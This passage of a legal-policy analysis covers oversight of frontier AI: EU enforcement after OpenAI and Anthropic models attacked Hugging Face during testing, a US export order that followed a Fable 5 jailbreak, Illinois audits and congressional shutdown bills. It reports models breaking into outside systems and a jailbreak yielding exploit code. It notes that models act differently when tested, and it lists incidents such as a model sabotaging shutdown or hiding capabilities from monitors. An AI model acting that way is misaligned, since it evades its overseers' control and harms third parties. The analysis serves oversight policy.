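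The Commission rejects that reading. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against a provider whose loss of control over a model affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was a little more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

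This is sensible policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it is harder to find support for it in the Act. The exclusion depends on when a model reaches the market and does not mention the effects of a test. It has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not planned for their models to attack real companies. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market, which presupposes some power to act before release. However, the Commission wrote that provision itself and cannot use it to widen the Act.

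The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If customers in Europe could already use Sol, a test in July came after its release, and OpenAI's duties to control the model's risks already applied. Much might then depend on whether the tested version counted as the same model as the one on sale. The AI Office's November question about which models were involved may therefore matter more than the general dispute.

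Timing is another difficulty. Both companies announced their break-ins in July, and the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August. The duties had already applied for nearly a year, but a company would surely object to a fine for earlier events, because EU law generally forbids retroactive punishment. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor containment or incomplete reporting had continued into August.

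Even on the narrow reading, providers cannot withhold their test results from the Commission once a model is on the European market. The Commission can then ask how the company tested the model before release and what went wrong. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have dealt with a model's safety risks by the time they release it. The gap in oversight is widest for models that a company uses only internally or sells only outside Europe.

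### When the servers are in the United States

If a provider refuses the Commission access to a model that it sells in Europe, the Commission can order it to open a connection to the model, its weights and its hosting systems. Evaluators can then work from Brussels, even if the provider keeps its servers, weights and senior engineers in California, where European officials cannot enter its offices.

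An order can reach a foreign provider through the representative it must appoint in the EU. This representative is often a law firm or service company with no control over the model, so it can only pass the order on.

If the provider still refuses, the Commission can fine it. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so the Commission can normally collect only from the provider's assets in Europe. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million but have only a few million in Europe that the Commission could collect. Whether it paid the rest would depend on how much it wanted to keep its European customers.

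The Commission's remaining option is to restrict or withdraw the model under Article 93. A provider that obeyed would lose its European sales, a serious threat to a company that earns much of its income there. If it disobeyed and went on serving Europeans from California, national authorities might have to block the service, as Brazil did with X in 2024. Neither step would give the evaluators access to the model. The provider could also avoid the procedure by never offering its most capable model in Europe.

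A provider's own government may prevent it from cooperating, even if it wants to. Sharing model weights with officials in Brussels could count as an export under American law, and the Commission cannot grant an American export licence. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted to AFP that the delay over Mythos could happen again with another model.

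## The US export order against Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409 and said it created no licensing requirement. His officials still could not order a developer to submit a model for testing, but they could use export law to take one off the market.

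### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

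Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration had the NSA review the findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials then spent about 24 hours on the problem, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that the jailbreak was narrow and did not disable the safeguards in general.

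At 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

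The 90-minute deadline passed with both models still online. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Some later accounts, including a lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, attribute the deadline to the letter itself. If the Axios chronology is right, Anthropic refused an oral demand from senior US officials, then complied with a written order the same evening.

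*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter. Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model anywhere abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

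Anthropic cut off all its users, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical reason is convincing by itself, because access by any foreigner the company failed to screen out could have violated the order. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

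Britain's AI Security Institute was among the users that lost access. It had been evaluating the models at the time.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

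He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane puts the suspension at 18 days. The firm's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick's final letter attributes to Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

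Anthropic published a more detailed list. It promised selected government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the evaluators, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant" amount of computing power for tests and research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

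These promises gave the government much of what it could not demand under Executive Order 14409. No statute let it require evaluation access, but it obtained that access by using a restriction order, which it could at least claim the power to issue.

Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to its commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW. The controls may also have ended because the government had finished strengthening its own national security systems. On 12 June, an official had said that the model must stay locked down until that work was done, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which specific changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

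### How an "is informed" letter works

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export certain goods, software and technology. BIS normally specifies in published rules which items and destinations need one. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that particular exports need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

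BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including Nvidia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often come before a public rule. The Anthropic order was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

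Formally, the company may still apply for a licence, but it may not export while it waits. A wilful violation is a crime, according to a Justice Department court filing, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil penalties apply to each violation, and Fable was constantly answering foreigners. Anthropic could not have estimated the penalties for defying the order over a weekend, whereas Hoechst could afford to pay 1,000 ECU a day while it kept European inspectors waiting.

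Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817) lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It gives a notice to one person as an example of such a control.

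Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation allows a private letter but is aimed at a limited set of countries. The statute can apply more widely but sets out a process of interagency review and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process, what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, and whether other models had the same capability.

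### Is answering a prompt an export?

If a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug, Commerce's order assumes that Anthropic has exported the model to her. But the model runs on a server in the United States, its weights never leave that server, and she receives only text.

If she asks the same question while visiting San Francisco, nothing crosses a border. Export law can still apply, because a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

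Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the programmer's session as a release is "a considerable stretch". She never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website.

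In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the law did not already cover such access. The bill is weaker evidence than the BIS opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

The government has a good case about the weights. If an Anthropic engineer who is a Chinese citizen can open the weights file, she has direct access to the technology, so letting her open it is probably a release. But this argument would justify only a rule covering a small number of employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could also have excluded some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

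**Distillation.** Commerce will probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it would be awkward for the company to call the danger theoretical.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one. The comparison seems right for the programmer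 in Toronto. It is less persuasive for someone sending millions of questions through thousands of accounts, but a limit on mass querying would address that without cutting off everyone else.

**Dangerous answers.** Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable wrote a working attack for a user abroad, the answer itself might therefore be an export, and the government would not need to show that the model had been released. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying a controlled item, and most of their answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To defend a complete ban on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers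 from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

**The military-intelligence limit.** Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities support a finding that foreign intelligence services would want the models. The order's reach is harder to defend. The government could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would fail because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer in Canada. That argument supports restrictions on users whom Anthropic cannot identify, but it does little to justify cutting off the British government's testing institute.

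**The published-software exception.** Export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution (15 C.F.R. 734.7). The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defence because so many people had access to Fable. I doubt it would work, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use the model could not download it or pass it on. Anthropic would also have trouble arguing both that its users never received the model and that it had already published the model to them. A developer that releases its weights for anyone to download could use the exception much more easily. Export rules are therefore harder to apply to openly released models, which are also the hardest to recall.

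Rozenshtein called the order "at least facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the text is public, the claim over weights still looks reasonable, but the claim over ordinary use looks weak.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian programmers working from Canada. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to set the order aside and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable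 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. None of these accounts reports a ruling, so the legal questions remain open. Judges normally dismiss a case once the challenged order has been withdrawn. They sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat its action, and Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. Congress also exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people generally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger would largely have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

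Anthropic had reasons to negotiate rather than sue. It had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and it needed its best products back quickly. A lawsuit might have taken months, while the talks took less than three weeks. The government therefore got compliance and new commitments from an order that a court might have struck down.

### Other powers, and the steel mills

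Export law is only one of the powers a president might use without new legislation. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* ranks the Defense Production Act first. This Korean War statute lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has since defined very broadly. Section 705 lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In January 2024, the Biden administration began using the Act to make developers report safety-test results. Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later.

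Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the government put its contracts ahead of a company's other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, officials could give scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety conditions. LawAI thought this unlikely, partly because no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress must also renew the Act periodically. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so an order after that date would depend on a later extension.

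The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used the Act to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it fits remote access better than the export rules do. But the Berman Amendment forbids using it to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is also of little help, because it was written to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States.

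*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) limits what a president can do without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do so. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

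Justice Jackson, who had upheld the seizure of a savings association five years earlier, wrote the concurring opinion that courts now follow. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress opposed it. Government lawyers still rely on the first category in national security cases, for example in a Justice Department filing about foreign investment.

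An executive order that put officials in charge of an AI developer, with no statute behind it, would look much like Truman's. Lutnick, by contrast, cited an act of Congress. If that act covers remote use of a model, the order belongs in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power. If it does not, the government has to rely on the president's own powers, and Congress has neither granted nor clearly refused the necessary authority.

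### Supplying a service and accepting oversight

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in Washington and California. According to Reuters (2026), the company claims that the Pentagon is punishing it for its views on AI safety, in violation of the First Amendment. Reuters also found five national security lawyers who thought the Pentagon may have overstepped. HSF Kramer reported that the litigation was still under way in the summer.

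The February dispute was about supply. The Pentagon wanted to use a product in ways that its maker would not accept. Oversight instead requires a company to show officials what its product can do, or to stop selling it if it is dangerous. A developer might refuse to build weapons but willingly let inspectors test its models, and a court could reasonably protect that refusal without weakening inspection. The Defense Production Act contains both kinds of power. Section 705 could help officials learn what a model can do, while the power to prioritise contracts could force a developer to serve a customer it would rather turn down.

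The two disputes are hard to separate because the same government is behind both. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Officials had received a specific warning about Fable from a company that had invested in Anthropic, so spite is not the only possible explanation, but they gave no public reason that would rule it out.

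### A fast response or a licence without a law

Supporters can say that the government learned of a possible danger and removed it within about two days, whereas a new statute might have taken years. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of capability they exist to govern. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a milder defence, describing the order as a disputed safety measure taken with the wrong instrument and suggesting that officials targeted foreigners mainly because export law was the only tool they had ready.

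People still dispute how serious the danger was. Anthropic says older and weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says Commerce's own AI testing centre found Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government never published its evidence. There was also no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

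The main objection to the order is about procedure, and would stand even if the danger was real. In his final letter, Lutnick set no criteria for a future order and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. SVB's owners also lost control before they had a hearing, but the law set out the grounds for seizure in advance and let them go to court afterwards. In June, developers could not look up what level of risk would get a model banned. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody had seen the order coming, and that developers would now have to keep watching for "creative" enforcement.

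Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes furthest, concluding that the administration now decides which models come out, when, and who gets them first, although Congress never gave it that power. At officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It received approval for a broad launch in July. OpenAI was under no order, but it had just seen the one imposed on Anthropic. The paper warns that a president could use this power to reward a favoured company, or to demand politically agreeable answers as a condition of release.

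The comparison to licensing is fair for the few frontier companies, because they now have good reason to treat an official's request as an order. It is slightly exaggerated, since developers have released many models without anyone's approval. A true licence would also come with published conditions and a right to apply, which developers might welcome.

The same method would work poorly against a developer with less to lose in the United States. A letter was enough for Anthropic because it is an American company that runs its models on servers it can control. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce Amazon's findings include Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick could not have switched off with a letter because its developer is Chinese.

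Several of the order's critics still think the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. He had also argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated that position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night it shut the models down, but said the power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would create such a power.

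## Audit and shutdown by statute: the Illinois law and the bills in Congress

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), six days after the Commerce Department lifted its export order against Anthropic's models. An auditor will read a developer's safety records, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. Two bills in Congress would add that power, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

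### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

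The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

The developer must show the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of anything it has published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but an auditor who reads hundreds of documents without taking notes could easily miss a contradiction between two of them.

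The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act's main duties. The most important is to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The developer writes this framework and sets its own danger thresholds. If it promises to spend a week testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor checks that the tests happened and took a week, but does not have to decide whether a week is long enough.

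Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

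If a developer refuses an audit, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a developer that fails to publish the report or doesn't follow its own framework. The Act doesn't list withholding records from the auditor as a violation, but the attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access does not satisfy the Act. This argument would probably work against a company that showed the auditor nothing, but less well against one that withheld a few files.

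Developers outside Illinois can still refuse an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let developers voluntarily seek certification from a private body in return for some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state but would not require developers to hire them.

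### What an audit needs to find anything

An auditor may be able to tell from a developer's records whether it kept its promises, but needs far more access and computing power to find a dangerous behaviour that the developer has missed.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, an auditor who runs *n* of them has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The auditor would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 3 million if the behaviour occurred once in a million tasks. If each task used $10 of computing power, the two tests would cost about $300,000 and $30 million.

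If a developer's customers run 10 million tasks a day, the rarer behaviour would occur about ten times daily. An auditor may therefore learn more from the developer's logs than from any test the auditor could afford, provided that the developer kept the logs and someone can recognise the behaviour in them. An auditor can also shorten the search by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause trouble, but needs to know the system well to choose them.

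An auditor also needs a version of the model without its safeguards to test what it could do if someone got round them. A refusal to help with a cyberattack when the safeguards are on shows that they worked that time, but reveals little about what the model could do without them. Some models behave better when they detect a test, so an auditor may also need access to the weights to study what happens inside the model.

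The Illinois Act does not explicitly mention any of this. It requires access to "materials", and a developer could argue that checking compliance with a written framework does not reasonably require working credentials, computing power or an interview with an engineer. The developer could hand over every document and still prevent the auditor from testing the model. It also would not have to run any test that its framework did not require. The European Commission's evaluators have a much stronger legal position, since they can demand weights, source code and hosting systems by formal decision.

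Employees may fill some of the gaps. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of outside review, depending on a developer's size.

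The bill would require a large frontier developer to have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but would also give the auditor access to the developer's staff and systems. A developer counts as large if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A start-up with little revenue could therefore be exempt from the Illinois audit but still need this one.

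A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. This would be a private body licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. To qualify, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will carry out its assessments.

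The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to calculate this, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

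The bill's access rules are much stricter than those in the Illinois law. The developer must promptly give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information the verifier reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access. Withholding access can cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general can ask a judge to order the developer to provide it.

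The verifier would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time and see the full report and supporting papers. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

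These reviews would cover models that a company uses only internally, where oversight under the EU's AI Act is weakest.

### Private auditors and the risk of capture

Congress could instead give the work to government inspectors. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because they can change their methods as the technology changes, while technical standards written into a statute soon go out of date. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, hopes that verifiers will compete. A supporter at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases, thinks the bill would build expertise outside the executive branch.

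That last reason became stronger in 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold models from Britain's testing institute and the Commerce Department banned two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence. A private verifier could provide a second opinion. It could also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, which matters because so few people can do the work.

The danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Andersen had good reason to fear losing such a valuable client, so Enron did not need to make the fee depend on a favourable opinion. The Illinois rule against conditional payments would not have removed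 that fear.

Competition among verifiers could make this worse, because developers would choose their own verifiers and might favor leniency over skill. If five companies met the bill's threshold for very large developers, a verifier that lost one of them as a client would lose a fifth of its possible customers.

The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding. They could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, and Congress's audit office would report on their independence every year. But the bill would also shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might attract more verifiers to a risky business, but it would remove one of their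 main reasons to be careful.

Government inspectors can be pressured too. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to act on what they found, even though the bank had not chosen them. It would be better for the under secretary to assign a licensed verifier to each developer and charge the developer a fee. Verifiers would remain outside the government but would not have to please a developer to get its business.

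### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of these reviews would stop a model that was already causing harm. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed an emergency power on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face two days earlier. Lieu said the bill was needed to prevent AI from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

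The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It would cover a system only if the company also offers it to others through an online service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions by rule.

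Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability. It would have to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the system.

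The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
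- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The power therefore applies after something has gone wrong. It would not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, because officials feared what someone might do with the model but did not allege that any of these incidents had occurred. The last kind of incident is very broad and, read literally, might cover an AI agent that reorganised a customer's files when asked only for a summary. The bill requires the secretary's response to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor.

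The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. It counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's network plainly was not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased. Lieu and Moran could remove the doubt by covering any test in which a model reaches an outside system without permission.

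Before issuing an order, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. They might need the kind of warrant required in Barlow's for such an inspection.

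The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

### Twenty million dollars a day

A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as having no shutdown capability. The effect of the higher penalty depends on the company's size:

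| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million compared with daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | Nearly 15 days' revenue |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | One day's revenue |
| $50 billion | $137 million | About three and a half hours' revenue |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could, in theory, keep the model running and pay about 15% of that revenue in penalties. But if its profit margin were below 15%, it would lose money every day it refused to comply. The penalty is also larger than the daily maximum under EU competition law, which is 5% of daily turnover, or about $6.8 million for the same company. The EU maximum would be higher only for companies with more than about $146 billion in annual revenue, such as Alphabet.

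However, the department could impose the penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the company would pay long after the emergency. A court order would work faster, and the bill lets the department refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal judge to enforce the shutdown. Executives who ignored the judge would risk contempt, which a rich company cannot treat as an ordinary business cost.

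### Who has to go to court

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The developer could demand a hearing, see the information behind the order and require the government to justify it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Defying either order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

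This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic had in June, but except on constitutional grounds, no judge could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. An order like the June suspension, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end without an ordinary court examining it. The secretary would at least have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, notify Congress within three days, and find different facts before imposing another provisional order on the same activity.

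The bill would also make this the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export law for that purpose. It might still cite another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, and a judge would have to decide what really motivated the order.

In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. Under the proposal, as CNA describes it, a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators left for the election campaign soon afterwards and had not taken the idea further by late October.

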